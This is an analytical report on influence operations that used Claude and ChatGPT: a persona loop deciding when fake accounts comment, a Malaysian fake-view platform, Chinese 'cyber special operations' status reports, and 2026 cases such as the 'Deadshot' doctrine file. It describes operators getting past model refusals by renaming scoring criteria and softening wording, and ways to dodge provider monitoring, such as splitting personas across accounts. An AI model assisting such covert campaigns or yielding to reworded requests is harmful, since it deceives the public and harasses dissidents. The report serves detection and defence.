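Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to help run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments for these accounts, much as ChatGPT had for other operations. Claude also decided when an account should comment, which Anthropic considered especially novel.

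### The loop

Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a format that puts information in labelled fields so programs can read it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's full report, the operator could use these records to track each persona's attributes, past engagement and the narratives it promoted. A fictional record might describe Elena, a 44-year-old accountant in Milan who writes in Italian, worries about heating bills and commented twice last week.

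Anthropic's description implies a loop like this:

1. A real person posts something, such as a complaint about a gas bill. Claude receives the post along with Elena's record and the client's political aims.
2. Claude decides whether Elena should comment on the post, like it, share it or ignore it.
3. If she should comment, Claude writes the reply in her language and voice. If the reply needs a picture, Claude writes a prompt for an image generator and evaluates the result.
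4. The account acts, and the operator's system adds the action to Elena's record for next time.

Ignoring a post may be the most useful of the four options, because an account that answered every post about gas would soon look automated. Ignoring also leaves no public trace, so while Facebook can see Elena's activity, only the provider knows which posts Claude told her to ignore.

Likes and shares contain no text from the model, so a search for Claude's words would miss them. Networks that write a lot are easier for outside researchers to investigate. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 American election and produced over 130,000 posts, or about 190 each. A network that mostly liked and shared other people's posts would leave researchers much less to read.

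The operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when real users accused them of being bots. A company that ran automated accounts openly could have had them confirm that they were automated.

### Four campaigns and unnamed clients

At least four campaigns ran on this system. Between them, they promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation, and supported Albanian political figures and Kenyan development projects. They also sent messages about energy security to European audiences and about cultural identity to Iranian audiences.

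All the clients were outside the United States, but Anthropic did not name them or say how many there were. It thought the narratives looked like the work of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that any state was involved.

According to Anthropic, the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Even 20,000 would mean about 200 for each persona. But engaging may mean only liking a post, which its author may never notice, so the figure is a better measure of how active the personas were than of whom they persuaded. None of their content went viral, but the operator had aimed instead for accounts that lasted and expressed moderate views.

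Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the service. For all the cases in the 2025 report, it credits classifiers and two methods of analysing conversations in bulk: Clio, which groups similar conversations, and hierarchical summarisation, which summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. Bulk analysis suits the loop well because a single request about Elena and a gas bill could be role-play, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares many requests.

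Outsiders could not repeat the comparison. SecurityBreak complained in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025) that Anthropic had published neither the operator's prompts nor the names of the social media accounts. The blog guessed at some likely prompts and wrote detection rules for them, treating prompts as indicators of compromise (IOCs), the technical traces that security analysts share. In one of these prompts, the operator asks whether "my bot account" should like, comment on or ignore a post. A real operator would not need the word "bot", because the model can make the same choice for an account called "Elena".

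### A platform aimed at Malaysia

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on GTG-84005, a case involving a commercial platform with roughly 1,000 fake accounts on X, about ten times as many as in the earlier case. The accounts mainly targeted people in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. In its documents, the operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but it passed the platform off to others as a defence against cyber threats and disinformation.

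The operator supplied census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records, and used Claude mainly to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The system concentrated on race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.

The account network had its own software, which "warmed up" each account by making it look real for a while before using it in a campaign. The software also regularly renewed each account's network address and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for managing the network.

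A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, which would be 1,000 from each of the network's thousand fake accounts if they supplied all the views. The request was revealing whether or not the operator called the accounts fake, because nobody can set how many times a thousand independent people view a politician's posts.

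In the Malaysian case, the evidence of a political purpose comes from the targets and the voter data. Fake views alone would not show it, because a musician or a shop could also buy them. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that has tested platforms' defences against paid manipulation since 2019, bought fake engagement for non-political posts and found that such services were still widely available.

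The dashboards also recorded the likes and views the fake accounts had generated, which ran into the millions for one senior government official. Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operator's own tools, and a vendor has a reason to show customers large numbers. The request for a million views likewise does not show that anyone delivered them. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say who made the request, who paid for the Malaysian work or whether it concerned a particular election. Anthropic also established no link to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim or his office.

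The visible parts of the operation were less impressive than its advertising. Its fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, used a domain registered in May 2026. The site published real Malaysian reports under invented names after Claude had rewritten them several times. It also carried material from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without attribution. A linked YouTube channel had posted one video.

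### What Claude refused

The operator also wanted intelligence dossiers containing allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude researched those named and found nothing to support the allegations. At one point it identified a document as material for political defamation and refused to continue. It also objected to language that explicitly evoked a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

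Anthropic says that Claude refused or partly refused requests at several points, but its examples concern documents and wording, and it mentions no refusal to build the account network or the setting for views. That may be because account software, like a posting script, looks harmless in small pieces. This suggests that a provider should look beyond wording, since the operator could stop using the language of psychological operations but would still need a thousand accounts and a way to control them.

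### Who was behind the platform

Anthropic's attribution caused some confusion in Turkey. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026) carried a denial from Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, a company also known as BBS, which said it shared only a similar name with the internet domain in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had named BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, so the denial does not contradict Anthropic, but it also does not show how the named company would respond.

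In November 2026 Malaysia's communications ministry told parliament that the national communications regulator was seeking clarification from Anthropic, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia seeks details from Anthropic over AI influence campaign* adds that the regulator would then decide whether to take legal action. The regulator has a particular interest in the answer because the operator had pursued a contract with it, though Anthropic found no evidence that the operator got one.

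### Evidence without a confession

The Data Center Bandwagon operators explained in a work report how their personas would back one another up. The operator of the 2025 service gave the chatbot a persona and a political aim and asked what the persona should do. When the same request is repeated for a hundred supposed individuals, it shows that one party controls them all, even without such an explanation.

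This evidence depends less on the operator's honesty than a staff report does, since the operator isn't trying to impress anyone with a request about Elena. The operator also needs her record to be accurate, because otherwise she may reply in the wrong language or contradict what she said last week. A provider can also compare the model's decisions with what happens in public. Elena's account might happen to share a post a minute after Claude decides that she should, but that wouldn't happen a hundred times by coincidence.

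However, such requests reveal less about who is paying than the Data Center Bandwagon reports did. In the 2025 case, Anthropic could tell the campaigns apart by their narratives but could not identify the customers. A contractor has to tell the model what a client wants people to believe but can leave out the client's name.

An operator can also stop asking a chatbot for staff reports more easily than it can stop asking which account should reply. The reports take some time to write, but someone or something has to make the reply decisions all day, in several languages. Human staff are expensive. Fixed rules are cheap, but Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that accounts controlled by such rules behave fairly predictably. The operator could use another AI model, but it would then still be relying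 on a model to make these decisions.

An easier precaution is for the operator to send one persona at a time, use a different Claude account for each, and call them characters in a story. No single conversation would then show two personas under the same control. But if several personas were to react to the same post, the operator would have to submit that post from several accounts, which would give the provider a way to connect them.

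The Malaysian platform could have hidden more from the provider, which would have seen the dashboard being built but not used. Once Claude had helped build it, a customer could in principle change the number of views without sending Claude anything. However, Anthropic says Claude helped run the account network as well as build it, so in practice building and use were not fully separate.

### Innocent requests with the same structure

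Anthropic forbids using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns. Choosing which of several accounts should act is not deceptive in itself, and many honest users need help with it.

A restaurant chain might give the model a list of its branches' accounts and a customer's complaint, and ask which branch should answer. The accounts carry the chain's name, so a customer who gets three replies knows they all come from one business. But when a marketing agency does honest work of this kind, that doesn't show that its other requests are honest. In two of the cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that working advertising or marketing firms had run influence operations alongside ordinary commercial jobs.

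Customer-service software does something similar when it sends a refund request to one team and ignores spam. The person who answers may also use an invented first name. But the customer wrote to the company and expects it to reply, while the author of a post about gas bills has no reason to think that Elena works for anyone.

Requests from games can look even more like those of an influence operation. In a fictional example, a player insults the king, and the game prompts the model to choose which of twelve villagers should object. The villagers have ages, opinions and memories, just as Elena does. But the players have chosen to take part and know that the villagers are invented, and nothing the villagers say leaves the game. An operator could claim to be writing a game, but would still have to give the model real people's posts. Investigators could search for one of those posts and check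 whether one of the supposed villagers had replied to it.

Some research differs from an influence operation mainly in where it takes place. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) tested whether bots could pass as humans while influencing political discussion. Each bot had a persona and could like, comment, post and reply. It read about 30 recent posts, dealt first with messages addressed to it, and went back to reading if it had nothing to add. The requests sent to the model could look much like those in the 2025 case. But the researchers ran the bots on a closed site, built for the test with the social media software Mastodon, so they had no access to a public debate.

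Morosini and colleagues did not have that safeguard. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 American presidential election, to study which posts X recommended to different kinds of users. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the accounts, using 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

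The accounts did not disclose what they were. The researchers added pauses to imitate human browsing, gave each account a network address that matched its supposed location, and automated the recovery of accounts that X had locked. They also told the model to act on at least one post in five. The accounts were shown more than 200,000 posts, so the model would have taken at least 40,000 actions if it obeyed, although some of these may only have been opening the replies.

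This study would be hard to tell from an influence operation by its structure alone. One party controlled a thousand invented people on a real platform and tried to avoid detection. The accounts had a real audience, since users can see who likes their posts. The researchers had an exception from their ethics board and legal advice from a law clinic, but neither would appear in a request to the model.

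The provider could have seen some differences. The model could not choose to comment or share, and the accounts published nothing of their own. The prompts described each persona, whereas the operator of the 2025 service also told Claude what the clients wanted to achieve. Each of the 14 personas controlled 80 accounts, divided into groups that differed only in the age, gender or location shown to X. That design suits an experiment, but it would be an odd choice for an operation trying to look like a crowd of separate people.

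## China's "cyber special operations": status reports from a single account

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user mainly edited status reports like this one about what the user called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. Unlike the requests about single personas in Anthropic's 2025 case, the reports described in plain words what whole teams were doing.

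### The campaign against Takaichi

Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China. The user's draft plan had six parts:

- Post negative comments about her and amplify them.
- Attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents.
- Build up online pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users.
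- Accuse her of far-right leanings.
- Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
- Spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

Few operational requests are as revealing as this one, because the plan itself included fake foreign residents. ChatGPT gave no advice on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while.

The status report at the end of October followed the plan closely but left out Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

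OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found that it had appeared in small numbers since late October on X, on the blogging service Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. Many of the accounts were only days old. They used memes to tie Takaichi to a nationalist group and to complain that American beef had taken over half the Japanese market. In November, a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel posted essentially the same video with both versions, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese.

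This is good evidence because the user gave ChatGPT the far-right and tariff themes before the posts appeared, and so can't have taken them from the posts. An outsider would also have had trouble finding the hashtag. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views by 28 November, most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

It is less clear whether the operators used another AI model. The material OpenAI found did not seem to come from its own models, but one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, OpenAI thought the campaign had likely used Chinese models run on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's written account says only that the campaign appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators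 could have used an image generator for the cartoons and written the plan themselves.

### What the other status reports claimed

The user claimed that 300 operators in one province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and mentioned similar teams in other provinces. From this, OpenAI inferred that China had at least hundreds of people doing such work. The user said the operators had posted millions of times on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands of times on more than 300 foreign platforms. They had thousands of accounts, many of them fake.

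The teams also used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and prepare internal documents. In one monthly report, the user said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer seeing how they are used. If the claim is true, the user had no obvious need to use an American company's chatbot for the paperwork, and OpenAI does not explain why they did.

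The user referred to more than 100 tactics at different times. Some were familiar from other Chinese operations, such as flooding a critical discussion with irrelevant posts. Others used the platforms' rules against dissidents. Operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, who had about 11,000 followers on X, until he argued back, and then to have filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They wanted X's automated systems to restrict his account. They also claimed to have made dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find the copies.

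Many of the tactics combined online and offline pressure. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were genuine. Officers might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. The user said that operators once posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

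The user reported successes, including dissidents who had lost followers or stopped posting, but also some poor results. Platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within days. In another case, a unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures make the reports somewhat more believable, because someone who only wanted to impress a superior would probably have left them out, although the superior may have cared mainly about the number of posts.

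### Which claims OpenAI could check

Most of what OpenAI knew about the wider system came from one user's status reports, so it looked for public traces of the events they described, with varied results.

| Claim by the user | What OpenAI found | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Takaichi campaign launched a particular hashtag | Posts with the hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025 | Matched |
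| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" exposed over 20 dissidents | The same phrase in the logo of revealscum.com | Matched |
| Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Fake obituaries and gravestones from August 2023 | The event matched, but not its authors |
| Operators linked three dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts on many sites from about mid-2023 that always named the same three people | The content matched, but not its authors |
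| Operators created fake dissidents on Bluesky, a social media platform | Five copies of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Plausible |
| Mass complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | The restriction was in place on 29 November 2025 | Plausible, but the cause is unknown |
| Teams tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Earlier cases of users in China seeking to use open-weight models | Plausible |
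| Operators posed as American immigration officials | No public trace | Unchecked |
| Operators forged documents from an American county court | No public trace | Unchecked |

The website connects this user to Spamouflage, whose operators had worked on the site's design in 2023. Anyone who visited the site could have copied the phrase from its logo, but an outsider would have had little reason to write a status report describing the site as their own organisation's work.

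The false obituary is weaker evidence than the hashtag because the user could have read about it in earlier press coverage. The Chinese service of Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, reported in October 2023 that mass-produced death notices for Jie had spread that August. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023. The rumours therefore did circulate, but OpenAI did not attribute the X account to any operation.

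One X account links the Takaichi campaign to the harassment of dissidents. On 19 November 2025 it posted five attacks on Takaichi with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it replied nine times to a post in which the dissident Teacher Li quoted research by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused both of spying. The ChatGPT user had separately described attacks on Li and the group, so the same people probably ran both campaigns, unless the account had changed owners.

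The most alarming claims have the least support. *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, a CNN story by Lyngaas, opens with the fake immigration officials and presents them as the user's allegation. OpenAI could find no trace of this online, and the user had not named the dissident. The forged court documents were meant to persuade a social media platform to remove content. The platform might still have them, but the user had not named it either. The user also quoted a Chinese security official as saying that the attempt had not been completed but showed potential.

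Both claims are plausible. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents in the United States through fake accounts and of hacking into their livestreams. Those allegations involve similar conduct, but they can't confirm a particular visit by men disguised as immigration officials.

### The link to law enforcement

OpenAI does not say what convinced it that the user was connected to Chinese law enforcement, but much of the published evidence suggests a connection. The user described arrests, interrogations and the work of public security officers, and had access to a security official's remarks. Earlier public reports had tied China's public security forces to campaigns against Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders. The exhibition hall website belonged to Spamouflage, which Meta had also linked to Chinese law enforcement.

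"Associated with" could describe a police officer, a civilian employee or a contractor who wrote reports for the police. News stories were often less careful. Lyngaas and Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) both call the user a law enforcement official. OpenAI names no person, agency or province, and writes only that "the available evidence suggests" a wider strategy by Chinese law enforcement. This caution is justified because what OpenAI knew about other provinces came from one user in a single province.

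The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the accusation twice. On 26 February its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. The next day she called the allegations completely groundless, Jiji Press reports. The ministry's English transcripts for the two days, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and its February 27 equivalent, include neither answer. In the remarks the two agencies quote, Mao did not address the hashtag or any other detail OpenAI had published.

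### After the refusal

ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the campaign began within about two weeks. At most, the refusal may have made the work clumsier. ChatGPT would probably have suggested a more natural Japanese hashtag, for example, and the operators didn't find one until November.

From the October request alone, OpenAI would have known that somebody wanted to discredit Takaichi, but not whether anyone had tried. The status report that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit showed that the campaign had gone ahead, and it contained a rare phrase that investigators could search for. None of the public posts seemed to come from ChatGPT, so a search for text it had generated would have found nothing.

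The user apparently did not take the refusal as a sign that OpenAI might be reading the chats. Lyngaas reports that OpenAI compared the chats to a diary. They were more useful to investigators than most diaries would be, because the user was writing for readers who needed to know which accounts, platforms and tactics the teams had used.

CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reports that there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account behind the operation. A provider that judged the operation by its use of ChatGPT would have seen one person editing documents, but those documents described 300 people in that person's province alone, most of whom may never have used ChatGPT.

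OpenAI argues in its newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that the case should be judged by "institutional capacity" rather than by how far the posts spread. That makes sense for harassment, since a fake obituary can do harm even if it reaches only one family. OpenAI also gave the case no rating on the Breakout Scale, although it rated three other influence operations published the same day. But capacity is hard to measure from outside, and OpenAI had to rely on the user for the number of operators, whereas it could count the views on a YouTube video itself.

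### Banning or watching

This sequence creates a dilemma for providers. If OpenAI had banned the account as soon as ChatGPT refused the plan, the user could not have submitted the status report from that account two weeks later, and OpenAI might never have learned about the hashtag. It is harder to tell what else OpenAI would have missed, because OpenAI does not date most of the other status reports.

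Leaving such an account open, however, means continuing to help the people using it. ChatGPT went on editing documents for people who said they were harassing dissidents and their families. Waiting can also delay warnings to victims and platforms. A provider could warn the platforms while it keeps watching, but if the platforms then remove the fake accounts, the operators may guess that they have been discovered.

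The case for watching this user instead of banning them is stronger than it would have been for Sneer Review, whose operators lost the tool that wrote most of their comments when their accounts were banned. Banning this user took away an editing tool that the teams could replace with their own models or do without. But almost any operator can find another tool, so a provider that followed this reasoning consistently would rarely ban anyone it could learn from.

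OpenAI has not said when it banned the account or explained the timing. In February 2026 it said that it had "recently banned" the account, and Lyngaas writes that the ban came after OpenAI discovered the activity. CNA's *Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan influence op* says that the attempt was "detected in mid-October", but OpenAI gives that only as the date of the request. A model can refuse a request without anyone reading it, so OpenAI's investigators may not have known about the account when the user came back.

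Attacks on Takaichi continued into 2026, though nobody has tied them to this user. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, cited by CNA, reported that thousands of accounts spread false claims about her and her government, some in late January, before the election campaign. BusinessWorld reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, found 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels attacking her around the February election, and linked the X accounts to a Chinese campaign.

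## Standing instructions and staff paperwork: four operations on Claude in 2026

The Chinese user's status reports described work that other people did, mostly without ChatGPT. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four cases in which operators gave Claude part of the management. One had it draft staff contracts and advise on dismissals. Others wrote a mission or a set of rules for Claude to load in every session, so it could keep working with little supervision.

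### The radio station in Bangui

Anthropic removed the account of a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced material every day for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the city. Anthropic calls the case GTG-04001. The user coordinated with Russian state media and the Russian House, a cultural centre, and told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to avoid formatting that would make them look machine-written. Most of the stories read as if a local journalist had written them.

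The user also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", apparently meaning the Russian forces there. Claude wrote job descriptions, criteria for scoring articles and a procedure for dismissing people after three strikes. The operators then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude which employees to keep or fire.

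Radio Lengo Songo presented itself as Central African, and an independent local station would have no reason to make its reporters promise loyalty to foreign soldiers. A station owned by a political party, by contrast, might openly demand loyalty from its staff. Someone writing a contract is also less likely to exaggerate than someone writing a progress report, because the aim is to control employees rather than impress a superior. Anthropic does not say whether anyone signed a contract.

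When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. In an invented example, "supports the Russian presence: 20 points" might become "follows the editorial line: 20 points". A provider that reads the whole conversation can see that only the name has changed. In a new conversation, the renamed criterion would look like something any newspaper might use.

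Other requests would have been suspicious whatever they were called. The user forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, using original design files, and kept updated records on opposition politicians. The user also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

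Even so, Anthropic first identified the network through an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to both chatbots, each costing a little over €20 a month. The investigators traced the email addresses on the invoices to a man they identify as the local coordinator of Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Wagner Group. One OpenAI invoice bore the name of a recent employee of the French embassy in Bangui whom media affiliated with Politology had smeared.

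The first lead therefore came from billing records, and the contracts helped explain an operation that outsiders had already found. Anthropic does not date the contracts, so it is unclear whether the loyalty clauses had been on its servers for months before the tip or the user wrote them later.

The same network's requests to ChatGPT were much more mundane. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. Their users had mainly asked ChatGPT to translate and summarise press reviews about the country and to do open-source research. All Eyes on Wagner argues that such simple tasks would not immediately trigger any safeguards. If one man used both chatbots, as the invoices suggest, OpenAI could not have learned about the loyalty clauses from his requests to ChatGPT.

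This attribution has the best outside support of the four. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The station also appears in Politology's leaked budget documents. Daily Maverick's *Mbalula's covert meetings and manoeuvres of Russian influence agents* (2026) describes 76 internal documents in which Politology's agents report on their smear campaigns and election interference, and says that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, leads the organisation. The Insider's *Claude использовали для выпуска материалов Russia Today, Sputnik и РИА «Новости»* is more cautious, citing the Dossier Center, an investigative group, for the claim that part of the network passed to the SVR.

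The reports by All Eyes on Wagner and Daily Maverick are not fully independent of each other, because both rely on a leak of about 1,400 pages that the newspaper The Continent received. But the leak did not come from Anthropic, so it is still a check on Anthropic's account.

Anthropic rated the operation a Four on the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. The national broadcaster also aired some of the operators' material in return for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. An operation that already has a radio station can reach the public without winning over outsiders, so the rating reflects its access to the airwaves more than its persuasiveness.

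### Three Iranian institutions

In GTG-34001, Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda bodies. One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry and has a network of cultural attachés abroad. Another worked for a regional propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third worked for the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

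The users hid their location to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, yet kept telling Claude where they worked.

The documents they wanted may explain this. The user at the culture organisation produced a nine-part plan for international influence and complete arrangements for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, both for the ministry and with official branding. Such papers have to fit the institution's structure and use its name. The user could have typed "the organisation" and filled in the name later, but that would have added work to every document.

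A culture ministry may openly plan publicity, so branding alone does not reveal a covert campaign. But the same user also wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The operators also built systems of personas and had Claude write posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens.

Anthropic then checked what the users had said about themselves against public sources. In the Mashhad case, these confirmed the roles of the command room's two leaders, its strategic architect and its commander. The two ran a content factory called Manjanegh, or Catapult, where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to the services. For the Bina account, Anthropic used public sources and account data to trace it to a director-level official. It also found channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary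 Guards distributing the operation's content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app.

Public sources can confirm that a person holds a post, but not that this person was the one using Claude, since an impostor could have looked up the post too. The account data and the material on Eitaa make an impostor much less likely, and it is hard to see why one would draw up a funeral plan for the ministry. This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for the Sneer Review user who claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. However, Anthropic doesn't name the individuals or the public sources it used, so outsiders have to trust its account of the match.

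The users' official language also needed checking because they could have been using Claude to write as ministry officials. In several conversations, the Bina user wrote in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, the operators also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

### Why an agent's purpose is written down

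The Iranian users identified themselves while asking for help. More careful users could have left out some of the identifying details, but an operator who wants a model to work alone has less choice about what to leave out.

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The model itself remembers nothing from one session to the next, so the surrounding software has to supply whatever it needs to know. Operators often do this with a standing instruction file, a document that the agent loads in every session and that tells it its task and rules. A fictional file for a campaign against a new harbour might read:

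- Mission: turn the town against the harbour before the council votes.
- Never mention the shipping company that pays us.
- Do not use the words "client" or "campaign".
- Take facts only from the sources in list B.
- Leave at least ten minutes between posts from different accounts.
- Every Friday, write a summary for the director.

The agent receives the file of standing instructions before every job, whereas a new employee would need to hear them only once. Even when the job is to caption a photograph of a fishing boat, a content request that anyone might make, the provider also receives the mission and the reference to the company that pays.

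Repetition also makes the disclosure easier to find. Suppose an operator has 300 conversations with a chatbot and mentions the purpose in only one. A provider that examines a random tenth of the conversations has a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If the purpose is in a file that is included in all 300, the provider can expect to see it about 30 times.

Three hundred copies of a statement show that the operator kept using it, which makes a brief experiment less likely. The repetition doesn't make the statement more likely to be true.

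### The "Deadshot" file

The clearest example is GTG-84002, an operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A single user maintained an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. Claude received the persona's doctrine file, part of its setup, in hundreds of sessions. The file described a joint effort, in the region and across the Atlantic, "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work.

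The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation, which copied the identity of a real Swiss one, to publish human rights reports written for a state. The user also compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The Emirates deny repeated accusations that they back the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, according to NDTV's *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives*, an AFP report.

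Much of this resembles lawful work. Lobbyists research members of parliament, and human rights groups help witnesses prepare their statements. The file showed that one user was doing all of these things for the same purpose.

The user who requested the testimony borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write speeches about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The user told Claude not to mention the Emirates in either speech. Someone listening in Geneva could not have known from the speech that the omission was deliberate.

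Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether anyone gave the speeches. Its list of general trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says Anthropic cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The second statement is safer to rely on.

Anthropic links the operation to Emirati government officials "with high confidence", but its published evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. A list of intended recipients shows whom the user hoped to reach, but a consultant looking for a contract might address reports to officials who had never asked for them. The user also paid for the network of accounts, and an internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". This is good evidence of concealment, but it doesn't show where the money came from.

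Some of the activity is publicly visible, such as the nearly identical graphics that accounts on X posted under the hashtag #SudanIslamists on 4 June 2026. The graphics suggest coordination but do not show who ordered it, so the attribution to officials depends on Anthropic's account. NDTV reports that the Emirates did not immediately respond to AFP. They have denied supporting the Rapid Support Forces, but that is a separate accusation.

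Anthropic also has an Emirati investor, MGX of Abu Dhabi, although its stake is probably small and its influence limited, according to The Intercept (2026). If the investment affected Anthropic's judgement at all, it probably made the company less willing to make the accusation.

### Shared memory in an Iranian opposition network

The Deadshot file belonged to one user, but in GTG-84006 several people shared Viktor, an agent platform that ran on Claude. Anthropic linked these users to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran.

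Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory files, to which the users gradually added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing each session.

Files that grow like this can record what the operators worry about. If an editor bans a phrase because it makes a post look like MEK propaganda, the provider learns which phrase the editor wanted to hide. Anthropic has not published the list, but the network's first Instagram posts deliberately avoided naming the MEK. A file that contained the group's doctrine and also banned its name would be hard to explain as ordinary publicity.

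Because of the central files, the users did not have to coordinate with one another, but the files also let Anthropic connect the users. They did not share account infrastructure or show visible signs of working together, so investigators who looked only for common login addresses might have treated them as unrelated. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

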